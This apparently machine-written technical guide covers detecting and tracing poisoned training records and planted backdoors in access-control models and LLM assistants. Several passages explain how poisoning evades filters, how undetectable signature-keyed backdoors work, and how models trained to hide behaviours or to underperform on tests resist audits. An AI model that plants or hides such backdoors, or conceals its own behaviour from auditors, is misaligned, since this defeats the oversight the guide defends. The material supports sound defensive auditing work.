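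A slice can have a high z for legitimate reasons. The IT department, for example, probably receives administrator rights far more often than anyone else. Comparing each slice with its own past removes many such cases, because IT would have a high rate in both years, while Logistics would have gone from 5% to 62%. The remaining slices should go to the policy's owner, who can say which rates result from the rules.

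### Searching combinations of attributes

The false records might concern only contractors in Logistics at one site, and the auditor doesn't know in advance which combination of attributes to examine. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of attributes. A log with eight identity attributes, each with ten possible values, has 100 million combinations that specify all eight.

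| Attributes combined | Possible slices | Threshold for z |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 3.4 |
| Up to two | 2,880 | 4.3 |
| Up to three | 58,880 | 4.9 |
| Up to four | 758,880 | 5.4 |
| Up to eight | 214,358,880 | 6.3 |

The threshold rises slowly as more slices are tested, so testing many of them reduces statistical power only a little. The main constraints are computing time and slice size, because most combinations contain few or no records.

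Search programs start with single attributes and add one condition at a time. Adding a condition can only make a slice smaller, so once a slice falls below a chosen minimum size, the program can skip every narrower slice inside it. In the example log, each privileged request belongs to 255 slices, one for each non-empty combination of its eight attributes. The 2,060 privileged requests therefore have 525,300 slice memberships between them, so at most 26,265 (525,300 / 20) of the 214 million slices can contain 20 or more of these requests.

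A program can also skip slices that can't have a high approval rate. If a department made 500 privileged requests and received three approvals, no slice of at least 20 of those requests can have an approval rate above 3/20, or 15%.

A minimum slice size of 20 keeps the search fast and the statistics reliable, but it excludes the eight-record team from the previous example. The auditor could search smaller slices separately for requests to the most sensitive resources, which are few enough for a person to read them all.

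Combined slices overlap, so one set of false records will usually trigger many alarms. The 60 Logistics approvals might also raise the rates for the building where Logistics works and for its most common job title. An auditor can remove the Logistics records and test the other slices again to see which alarms those records caused.

### How the automated filters work

Slice comparison requires the auditor to name the attributes to compare. Automated filters instead score each training record and flag or remove the suspicious ones. The five kinds of filter below differ mainly in what they treat as suspicious.

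**Label-error detection** looks for records whose labels conflict with the rest of the data. It divides the log into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine and uses that model to predict the labels in the tenth. It repeats this with each part held out in turn, then flags a record if the model gave its recorded label a low probability.

**TRIM**, a trimmed-loss method, removes the records that the model fits worst. The auditor first guesses m, the number of poisoned records. The program trains a model on the whole log, computes each record's loss, drops the m records with the highest losses, and trains again on the rest. It then recomputes the loss of every record, including the dropped ones, and repeats until the set of dropped records stops changing.

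**SEVER** uses gradients to find suspect training records. A record's gradient gives the direction of weight change that alters the model's loss on that record fastest. SEVER finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, gives high scores to records whose gradients lie far out along it, removes those records and retrains the model.

**Activation clustering** takes all the records with one label, such as "approve", and groups them by the network's internal values, or activations, for each record. If the network approves poisoned records for a different reason than it approves genuine ones, the poisoned records may form their own cluster.

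**Spectral signatures** also uses internal values. For each label, it finds the direction in which these values vary most and removes the records farthest from the average along that direction.

All five assume that poisoned records look unusual beside honest ones. That assumption fails in the Logistics slice because it contains more false approvals than refusals. A model trained on the poisoned log gives approvals in this slice a probability of 62% and refusals 38%, so label-error detection would flag the 38 honest refusals before any of the 60 false approvals.

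TRIM does no better. A record with a probability of 38% has a loss of −ln 0.38, or about 0.97, and one with 62% has a loss of about 0.48. But nearly 5,000 honest records elsewhere have a loss of about 2.3, because they are refusals of ordinary requests or approvals of privileged ones, each of which happens only about a tenth of the time. If the auditor set TRIM to remove 60 records from the whole log, all 60 would come from these honest records. If the auditor applied TRIM to the Logistics slice alone, it would remove all 38 refusals first, and the model would then learn to approve everything.

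Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated the same failure with a small synthetic dataset of three groups of 20 points. They added 30 poisoned points to one group, the same ratio as in the Logistics slice. TRIM misclassified the genuine points as poisoned and made the damage worse, and SEVER gave similar results.

A trusted earlier version of the log changes this. Suppose the auditor trains a model on last year's data, in which Logistics had a 5% approval rate, and uses it to score this year's records. Every Logistics approval would have a loss of about 3.0, the highest in the log. If the auditor sorted the records by loss, the 60 false approvals and the 2 genuine ones would come first, and a person could check all 62 in an afternoon.

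Dolejš and colleagues built their defence in a similar way. They trained three models on data kept separate from the incoming files, each using different features, and accepted a new file only if all three agreed. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily disguised files and kept 84.5% of the clean ones. However, the heaviest disguise lowered the detector's recall only to 93.1%, while the lightest lowered it to 86.0%, so the 95.6% figure is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop the most harmful attack. In an access system, rejecting 15.5% of clean records could also remove much of the training data on small departments, since models tend to disagree on unusual but legitimate requests.

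### Results against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, SEVER, activation clustering and spectral signatures against their own attacks on groups. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned records, which an auditor wouldn't know, so the results are a best case for these two filters.

The next table covers the four groups tested in a set of face photographs, with twice as many poisoned records as the group had members. Each figure is the rise in error on the group, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on clean data. A negative figure means fewer errors.

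| Group | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

On average, TRIM reduced the damage from 33 points to about 12, and SEVER reduced it to about 18. These reductions are useful, but TRIM's effect was unpredictable. It removed all the damage to the first group and slightly increased the damage to the fourth. The filters were also unreliable against weaker attacks. With half as many poisoned records as group members, the damage to the second group was 12 points without a filter, 12 with TRIM and 13 with SEVER. On film reviews, TRIM gave no improvement with the smaller of two language models and reduced the damage by only about 8% with the larger.

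The other two filters were designed to find backdoors. Here the team tested them on the worst-affected group in each dataset.

| Data and filter | Poisoned records found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22 | 19 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22 | 29 |
| Reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 51 | 48 |
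| Reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 51 | 52 |

Activation clustering found every poisoned photograph but removed a quarter of the training data to do so. The model lost so much genuine information that its errors on the group hardly fell. On the reviews, spectral signatures found 13.3% of the poisoned records while removing 15% of the data, which is slightly worse than deleting records at random.

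Even the perfect score in the first row would be of limited use to an auditor. The filter could narrow the search to a quarter of the example log, but that is still nearly 12,900 records, of which 60 would be false. The auditor would need another method, such as the slice comparison, to find those 60.

None of these tests used tabular data, so they don't show how well the filters would work on an access log with an explicit department field. On other security data, according to NIST, activation clustering and spectral signatures both failed to counter backdoors in malware classifiers when the attacker left the labels correct. NIST also says that filtering works better when poisoned records make up a large share of the data, but the example attack needs only 0.12%.

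Another established method, Reject On Negative Impact, adds a record to the training data, measures the model's accuracy, and excludes the record if accuracy falls. One false approval among 50,000 records would hardly change the accuracy. If the test set comes from the same poisoned log, false approvals can raise the measured accuracy, so this method also needs test data that the attacker couldn't reach.

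### Why labels alone can't settle it

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no learning algorithm can resist a subpopulation attack. Like the proof by Gupta and colleagues, their theorem concerns an idealised learner that gives every record in a group the most common label recorded for that group. It also assumes that the data consist of separate groups, that the learner knows which group each record belongs to, and that there are only two labels.

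The attack copies every record in the smallest group and reverses the labels of the copies. It would add 38 approvals and 2 refusals to the original Logistics slice of 38 refusals and 2 approvals, leaving 40 of each. A learner would see the same data if the original labels had all been reversed before the attack. The labels don't show which half is original, so any rule that gave the right answer in one case would give the wrong one in the other.

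The smallest of k groups can contain at most n/k of the n records, so the attack never needs more than n/k poisoned records. It often needs far fewer. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, fewer than 2αn poisoned records are enough with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−αn/2). For example, with 1,000 records and five groups, the attack needs at most 200 poisoned records. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, fewer than 20 are enough with a probability above 99%.

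Real models don't fully meet these assumptions. Jagielski and colleagues cite work showing that nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models make decisions group by group, and evidence suggesting that neural networks may do so too. But a network can also learn from similar records in other groups, and in their experiments even heavy poisoning had little effect on some groups. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a filter must fail on a particular access log.

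The result also covers only defences that work without human input. A person can consult information outside the labels, such as the written policy, the time of each entry, or the approver's account. In the Logistics example, timestamps that the attacker couldn't alter would be enough to tell the 40 original records from the 40 copies. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that "there may be no substitute for careful data analysis." They suggest a carefully labelled validation set covering many different groups as one possible way around the result, though this requires knowing which groups to include.

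NIST cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The researchers made progress by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. However, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that guaranteed detection by this method requires solving an NP-complete problem, for which no generally fast solution is known, and that the method took too long to run in practice. The assumption is also a poor fit for a planted link between department and access, since seniority or job title may legitimately affect access more strongly.

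### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) proposes four filters against Beta Poisoning and reports that two of them achieved perfect accuracy on two image datasets. Beta Poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, creates records that lie close to one another and near the average of the class they imitate, so measuring distances exposes them. False Logistics approvals may also resemble one another, but so do genuine requests from people who do the same job, and a distance filter could remove both.

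More general assessments are less favourable. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors and against poisoned records with correct-looking labels. It bases this on work from 2021 and 2022, not on new tests of the latest filters. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, likewise finds that screening works poorly when poisoned samples look valid, and argues for several layers of defence because no single one is reliable.

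*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that filtering a language model's training data can fail even when the defender knows how the attack works. The attack adapts subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model even though the text appears unrelated to that trait. It survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. It could also plant behaviour that a password triggers. The experiments did not cover access decisions, but a company that fine-tunes its assistant on examples written by another model should record which model wrote them and what instructions it had, because reading the examples may not be enough to detect poisoning.

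Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the trained model as well as the data. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) describe a poisoning attack that labels examples of a new class as a familiar one. They say this could defeat AI-based access control. Their detector examines the trained model without access to the training set, so it could help an organisation that bought its model, but it can't show an auditor which records are false.

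### Poisoning or a change of policy

An auditor who finds 60 unexpected Logistics approvals still has to work out why they are in the data. The company may have opened a warehouse whose managers need to administer their own scanners, and not told the data team.

The NSA suggests looking at the speed of the change. Gradual changes more likely come from drift, the normal tendency of live data to move away from the training data, while abrupt and dramatic ones more likely come from an attack. This is a reasonable first check for many systems but a weak one for access decisions, where legitimate changes can also be abrupt. A new policy takes effect on a particular day, and a merger, which the NSA lists as a cause of drift, can bring hundreds of people with a new email domain into the log overnight, many of whom legitimately need privileged access. An attacker could also make false approvals look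 like drift by adding them to the log a few at a time.

The refusals are more informative. If the policy changed on 1 March, approvers should have stopped refusing the newly permitted requests soon afterwards. If they kept refusing similar requests from Logistics while the 60 approvals were appearing, at least some approvers were still applying the old rule. The auditor should compare requests for the same resources from people in similar jobs, because a real policy change may cover only some resources or jobs.

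A genuine change normally leaves traces outside the training data. Someone proposed it, and someone with authority approved it on a date before the first affected request. The people who received access probably used it, and the target systems have logs of that use. If the training data contains 60 approvals but the systems never created 60 sets of administrator rights, someone may have written those records only for the model to read. Matching rights don't prove that the records are genuine, because an intruder with an approver's account could have granted real access.

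Asking the approvers is often the quickest way to find out why the requests were granted. An approver who doesn't remember granting any of them may have lost control of the account. One who remembers them all and considers them routine may have been granting too much access for years. The auditor can decide whether the records belong in the training set without proving intent, because the policy's owner only has to say whether the rules allowed those grants.

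If nobody can answer before the next training run, it is usually safer to leave the 60 records out, because users report false denials far more often than false permits.

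## Testing the trained model

Leaving the 60 records out of the training data protects the next model, but the current one may already have learned from them. The most direct way to check whether it has is a counterfactual attribute test, in which the auditor submits the same request twice with one identity attribute changed. A model trained on the poisoned example log scores a privileged request at about 0.10 when it comes from another department and 0.62 when it comes from Logistics. With a threshold of 0.5, the model grants only the Logistics request. The auditor only needs to submit requests and read the answers, so the test also works when the training data is lost or belongs to a supplier.

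### Choosing requests and changing one attribute

The best test cases are requests that the policy forbids for both departments, because any grant is a false permit. If the policy treats the two departments differently, some difference in the answers is correct and is weak evidence of tampering. The auditor should include resources that the department has never requested.

Changing an attribute can produce a profile that no real employee could have. Suppose the auditor takes a tax accountant's request and changes the department to Logistics, which employs no tax accountants. The training data contained nothing like this profile, so the model's answer may be close to arbitrary. This probably explains why Nobi and colleagues obtained fewer access grants after overwriting six fields than after five. It is safer to start with job titles that exist in both departments, such as team assistant,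 and to check each altered profile against the personnel directory.

The auditor usually doesn't know which department to suspect. With 30 departments, they can submit each of 200 forbidden requests once per department, for a total of 6,000 submissions, and compare each score with the median for the same request. They should analyze the results separately for each kind of resource, because a link that affects only privileged requests would look weaker in an average over all requests.

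Scores give the auditor more information than decisions do. The auditor should average the differences in log-odds rather than the differences in probability, because the same shift in log-odds changes some probabilities much more than others. The auditor should also count how many decisions changed in each direction.

That count gives a simple significance test. If the department had no systematic effect, a changed decision would be equally likely to favour either side. Six changes, all in favour of Logistics, would then have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. An auditor who tests 30 departments should flag one only if it has at least 11 changes, all in the same direction, to keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%.

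### When other fields reveal the department

If everyone in Logistics shares a cost centre and an office, then department, cost centre and office all predict elevated privileges equally well in the training data, and many training methods spread the weight among them. The next table assumes that the model divides the link equally between these three fields. It starts with a privileged request from another department.

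| Fields changed to Logistics values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Department | 0.21 |
| Department and cost centre | 0.40 |
| Department, cost centre and office | 0.62 |

An auditor who changes only the department gets a refusal before and after the change. Starting instead from a real Logistics request would catch this fault, because changing its department lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.40 and turns a grant into a refusal. But changing the department has no effect in either direction if the model relies on the cost centre alone, or if the developers removed department from the model's inputs.

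To find such proxies, the auditor can calculate, for each value of every other field, the share of people with that value who work in Logistics. A cost centre where 97% of people work in Logistics is a proxy. The auditor then changes all the proxies together, copying the values from a real Logistics employee with the same job title, as if the requester had transferred. Fields that justify access in their own right, such as a security certification, should stay the same. If the combined change alters the decision, the auditor can test the fields one at a time to find which matters most.

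### Comparing the model with the written policy

Paired tests show whether an attribute affects the model's decision, but the auditor needs the policy to judge whether it should. The most complete comparison of the model with the policy covers every combination of values. A company with 30 departments, 40 job titles, three types of contract and five kinds of resource has 18,000 combinations, which a conventional classifier can score quickly. A program labels each combination according to the policy, and the auditor lists those that the policy forbids but the model grants.

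*ABAC Lab* (Bui, Mauvais and colleagues, 2025) provides five policies that an auditor can practise on, and software that checks a whole file of requests against a policy.

| Policy | Rules | Users | Resources | User–resource pairs | Permissions granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 6 | 21 | 16 | 336 | 43 |
| Project management | 5 | 19 | 40 | 760 | 101 |
| University | 10 | 22 | 34 | 748 | 168 |
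| Workforce management | 28 | 353 | 250 | 88,250 | 15,858 |
| Electronic documents | 25 | 500 | 300 | 150,000 | 32,961 |

A pair can involve several actions, such as reading and sending, so there are more requests to test than pairs. Testing just one action for every pair in the last row would take nearly two days with a language model that took one second per answer.

The two larger policies come from case studies of real companies' software, but a program generated the users and their attributes. Bui and colleagues also left out conditions that depend on time, so a method that works on these policies might miss a fault in a company whose rules include office hours or expiry dates.

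Their software can generate access logs from a policy and add wrongly granted entries. An auditor who trains a model on such a log knows where the fault is and can check whether the planned test finds it. For the trial to be fair, most of the wrong grants must be in one department, as they are in the example log.

Larger systems require sampling. If each attribute has ten values, a random sample of 10,000 combinations contains about 100 requests for each pairing of a department with a kind of resource. If the policy forbids all 100 and the model refuses them, the auditor can exclude a false-permit rate above about 3% for that pairing. The sample contains only about ten requests for any combination of three values, so the auditor can exclude only rates above about 26%. A link that covers only contractors in Logistics could therefore go undetected in a sample that would reveal a link to the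 whole department.

Another option is to extract readable rules from the model and check them against the policy, as Nobi and colleagues did with their decision tree. Their rule for one user, Dave, required one of his fields to lie between 31 and 63, although the numbers were only codes for categories. If the codes stood for departments, this condition would cover every department numbered from 32 to 62, whatever they do. Giving each department its own yes/no field avoids this problem.

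The tree is also more likely to include a small department if the auditor builds it from privileged requests alone. Logistics made 4.9% of the privileged requests in the poisoned log, but those requests are only 0.2% of the whole log. The auditor should then measure how often the tree and the model agree within each department, and confirm any suspicious rule by submitting matching requests to the model.

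### When nobody has written the policy down

Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) point out in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* that permissions in older systems often grow over many years without central control, and that the original documents may be obsolete or incomplete. Their system, LANTERN, uses a language model to write a program that reads the company's logs and runs a conventional rule-mining algorithm on them. A language model then turns the resulting rules into a plain-language summary that managers can check and correct.

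Rules mined from a log describe what people did, including any improper access that became routine. If the log is poisoned, the rules may include one that gives Logistics privileged access, so mining the last trusted version is better, if one exists. The auditor should also show managers the formal rule beside the summary, in case the summary omits a condition. Kumar and colleagues evaluated LANTERN on synthetic data, so it may handle the contradictions in a real log less well.

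Owners of the most sensitive resources can also write a short policy from scratch. Even one page of rules such as "only payroll staff may open salary files" gives the auditor something to compare the model's behavior with. For other resources, the auditor can list the departments that the model treats unusually well and ask each resource's owner why. If the owner can't give a reason, the link needs investigating.

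### What feature attribution shows

Feature attribution gives each input field a share of the credit for a decision. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Nobi and colleagues used, compares a request x with a baseline request b and follows the straight line between them. If F is the model's output, the score for field i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores of all the fields add up to F(x) − F(b). They measure a difference from the baseline, so a different baseline produces different scores. If the baseline is also a Logistics request, the department field gets a score of zero.

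Integrated Gradients can also give the same attributions to a combined effect of two fields as to two separate effects. Suppose the model adds 3.4 to the log-odds only when a request comes from Logistics (d = 1) and is privileged (s = 1), so that F contains the term 3.4ds. Along the line from d = s = 0 to d = s = 1, the derivative with respect to d is 3.4t, which integrates to 1.7, and sensitivity receives the other 1.7. A model that added 1.7 for every Logistics request and 1.7 for every privileged one would produce the same two attributions, although it would favour Logistics on all requests. Changing the department on an ordinary request distinguishes the two models, because only the second model's log-odds change. Nobi and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not establish how fields relate to one another.

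An average over many decisions can miss a small department. Nobi and colleagues based their overall ranking on 50 random grants because their workstation didn't have enough memory to run the method on more. The user field that ranked highest overall was not the one that mattered most for Dave. A random sample of 50 grants from the poisoned example log would contain no privileged requests from Logistics about 93% of the time, so the auditor should compute scores for those requests directly.

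A change in department's score between versions is better evidence of tampering than a high score alone, since the policy may use department legitimately. If department had little influence on how last year's model handled privileged requests but has most of the influence in this year's, the investigator knows which year's records to search.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values down into many separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features did suppress it. An investigator who finds a feature for "Logistics" inside an assistant should disable it and check whether the improper grants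 stop before calling it the cause.

### Paired prompts for language models

To test a language model, the auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated role or department. Attributes that the software adds from the directory should be tested separately from those that users state themselves. For an agent, the auditor compares the tool calls, because the agent can write a cautious reply and still issue the command that grants the rights. Each prompt needs several runs because answers can vary. If token probabilities are available, the auditor can compare the probability of approval directly and needs fewer runs.

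Studies disagree on how closely a prompt must match the trigger. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often still activated a backdoor, and that in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also worked and that their position in the prompt made little difference. But near matches rarely activated the language-switch backdoor of Souly and colleagues. The auditor should start with department names exactly as the directory writes them, then try variants such as "warehouse team".

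Some researchers doubt that anyone can find a backdoor without knowing what it is for. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that normal models are full of behaviour that looks like a backdoor. For example, a model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for arbitrary triggers would therefore produce many false positives.

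An access auditor has an easier task, because they already know which behaviour to look for and the company has records of most possible triggers. With 30 departments, 400 job titles and 70 email domains, there are 500 values to check. Trying each with 20 privileged requests takes 10,000 prompts, not counting repeats. This search would miss an email domain the attacker has not yet used with the company, and it wouldn't cover every combination of attributes.

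### Audits for an unknown behaviour

Researchers have run exercises in which auditors search a model for a planted behaviour without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites one such exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward system. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

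Human auditors are hard to find, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language-model agent as the auditor. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The agent could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses described the behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool.

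| Additional tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| The model continues varied pieces of raw text | Raw prompt | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | Raw prompt | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer begun for it | Raw prompt | 51.6% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

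One of the 14 behaviours depended on the user's identity. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and the tools that used the model's internal values didn't help. When the agent had the model write varied user messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew which claim to test.

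The same approach might reveal a planted link to a department in an access assistant, but it would probably work much less well. In one of the two versions, half the training conversations demonstrated the behaviour, compared with 0.12% of the records in the example log. If an assistant trained on that log invented requests in the same proportions, only about one in 500 would be a privileged request from Logistics.

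Models trained on examples of a behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it, and false tickets are examples of the behaviour. The models that were hardest to audit had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against admitting the behaviour, and the agent's success rate on them averaged 22.2%. Someone who only files false tickets probably can't add that kind of training, so it makes sense to ask the assistant which departments it favours, though a denial is very weak evidence that it favours none.

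All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the exercise can't measure the false-alarm rate on clean models. The agent could also make nine wrong guesses without failing. In the experiment with honesty steering, the models' outputs often included admissions of faults they didn't have.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

Microsoft's scanner, described in the 2026 paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, looks for a trigger without any information about the attack. It prompts the model with the special markers that structure a chat, which can make a poisoned model repeat parts of its poisoning data. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from the output and tests each one as a trigger. A string scores highly if it makes the model's output much more predictable, or if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then returns a ranked list of candidates. It needs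 the model's weights but no further training.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

The scanner seems less suited to finding an ordinary department name. The name appears in many legitimate tickets, so leaked text that contains it would not stand out. The planted link also has an effect only when the prompt includes a request for privileged access. And if the assistant always answers "grant" or "refuse", its output may be quite predictable without any trigger. An email domain that the attacker registered would be easier to find if it always led to the same answer. Microsoft says the method works best on triggers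 with one fixed response and may miss other kinds.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that can also find triggers made of ordinary language. When the researchers tried Microsoft's approach on a model they had backdoored, they found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoning data.

For their own method, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learned the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of the prompts activated it. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten test prompts and ranked the groups by how much the models' internal values differed. Groups on subjects close to the trigger also tended to rank highly, so an auditor could get a clue without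 guessing the trigger itself.

One of their backdoors resembles a false link between identity and access. The model was biased towards redistribution only if the user claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. The table compares this backdoor with three of the other seven they tested. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its conditions.

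| Trigger | Score with trigger | Score for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| A fixed deployment tag | 15 | 6.1 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The affiliation backdoor had the lowest score of the eight but was still easy to distinguish from harmless prompts. About 5% of its training data contained the trigger, roughly 40 times the share of false records in the example log, so a planted link to Logistics might produce a weaker signal.

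The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, a clean model to start from and a short training run for each audit. The method only ranks groups, so a person has to judge from the ranking whether the model is poisoned. Even in a clean model, about 26 of the 518 groups would rank in the top 5%. All the suspect models had between 7 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the method may behave differently on larger ones.

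The method is also harder to use when the trigger is a common word such as "Logistics". If the harmless prompts used for matching contain that word and activate the hidden behaviour, the copy learns it too and the difference disappears. The auditor should leave the company's tickets out of those prompts and introduce department names only in the test. The assistant's legitimate access rules would then also appear as differences, so the auditor would have to compare departments with one another. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test an access assistant, and it isn't clear how well this would work.

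They also tried to make the Harry Potter backdoor evade their detector. The version that best evaded detection responded to only 13% of triggers, down from 100%. This suggests that hiding the link may weaken it, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

### What queries cannot rule out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can modify any classifier so that no efficient test that works by submitting requests will find even one input on which the modified and original classifiers differ. In their example, a bank pays another company to train its loan model. That company could sell customers a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing the amount they ask for.

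The proof uses digital signatures. The modified model changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature, which takes a secret key to produce. Without the key, the auditor would have to forge a signature to see the hidden behaviour, and the proof relies on the standard assumption that this is computationally infeasible. Under other cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain simple kinds of network, even an auditor with the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor.

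An attacker who can only add records to a log has far less control than the trainer in these proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can find them. But spectral signatures missed most of the poisoned records in tests by Jagielski and colleagues.

The proof doesn't cover a department name used as a trigger, because it requires that inputs activating the backdoor almost never occur in normal data, and Logistics staff submit requests all the time. With enough varied requests, paired tests can rule out a strong link between privileged access and any single value in the directory.

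Tests can't rule out that a secret code in a free-text field triggers a backdoor. A code of ten letters and digits has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible values, far too many to try. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume that it may contain a backdoor.

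## Tracing a wrong decision back to its records

Traceback starts from one decision known to be wrong and works back to the training records that caused it. Suppose a team assistant in Logistics asks for administrator rights. The model trained on the poisoned example log scores the request at 0.62 and grants it, although the policy forbids it. The investigator has to find which of the 50,060 records raised the score above 0.5, and can ignore any record that looks odd but had no effect on this decision.

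### What to preserve

The evidence is easy to lose. A weekly retraining job may overwrite both the model and its training file, and an application may log a decision without the input that produced it. An organisation that suspects a fault should pause retraining and copy the following items before anyone tries to fix the model.

| Item | What it is for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The request exactly as the model received it | Replaying the wrong decision | Rebuild it from the ticket and the directory entries of that day |
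| The model version that answered, and its threshold | Measuring any change in the score | Retrain it from the data and settings, and expect small differences |
| The training set of that version, with each record's ID and author | Naming the records | Use a backup or an old export; with no copy at all, nobody can name them |
| Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training | Estimating each record's effect at different stages | Retrain and save new ones, or use a method that needs only the final weights |
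| Training code, settings and random seed | Repeating the training without certain records | Retrain several times and look for effects that appear every time |

The first step is to run the saved request through the saved model. If the score isn't the original 0.62, something in the copy is wrong, and tracing that model could lead to the wrong records.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on poisoned coding assistants, notes that methods for tracing poison in federated learning typically assume the developer stored gradient information during training. Developers of code-completion models don't store it. An investigator with checkpoints and the training set can recompute the gradients, which is a good reason to save both.

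For a language-model assistant, the saved request should include any documents the software retrieved to answer it. A false access rule in one of those documents could explain the decision without any poisoned training data, and would probably be easier to find than poisoned training data. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a tool that finds such texts, using three attacks and three datasets. The tool missed fewer than 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.7% of the clean ones.

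### Removing one record or a whole batch

The most direct test is to retrain the model without a suspect record and score the request again, but this doesn't work on the example log. Without one of the false approvals, the Logistics slice has 61 approvals out of 99, and the score falls only from 0.620 to 0.616. Removing one of the two genuine approvals instead has the same effect. With a neural network, a new random seed alone could easily change the score by more than that.

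The investigator would have to remove 25 approvals from the slice to bring the score below 0.5. There are about 10⁹² ways to choose 25 records from the log, so the investigator needs some other information to narrow down which records belong together.

Provenance can supply it. Suppose the log shows that one import account, which a script uses to load decisions from another system, wrote 75 records: all 60 false approvals and 15 records from outside the slice.

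| Records removed | Logistics slice afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 approved of 100 | 0.620 |
| One false approval | 61 of 99 | 0.616 |
| One genuine approval | 61 of 99 | 0.616 |
| 75 chosen at random | Usually unchanged | About 0.620 |
| The import account's 75 | 2 of 40 | 0.050 |

A random batch of 75 records contains no privileged request from Logistics about 86% of the time. As a control, it shows that removing 75 records doesn't by itself change the decision.

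The batch's precision, the share of its records that are poisoned, is 60 out of 75, or 80%. Its recall, the share of all the poisoned records that it contains, is 60 out of 60, or 100%. If the investigator puts the other 15 records back and retrains, the score stays at 0.05, so those records did not cause this decision. Somebody should still check them, because the same account wrote them and they might affect another department.

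Testing one account at a time can fail if the attacker used several. Suppose three accounts each wrote 20 of the false approvals. Removing any one account's records leaves 42 approvals out of 80, which lowers the score by almost 0.1 to 0.525, but the model still grants the request. An investigator who looked only at the decision would therefore clear all three accounts. Removing two accounts' records together lowers the score to 0.37.

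*UTrace* (2024), which traces poison to the data owners who supplied it, proves more generally that even exact retraining without one owner's data can fail to expose that owner. When several owners have supplied poison, approximate methods of removing data sometimes work better than exact retraining.

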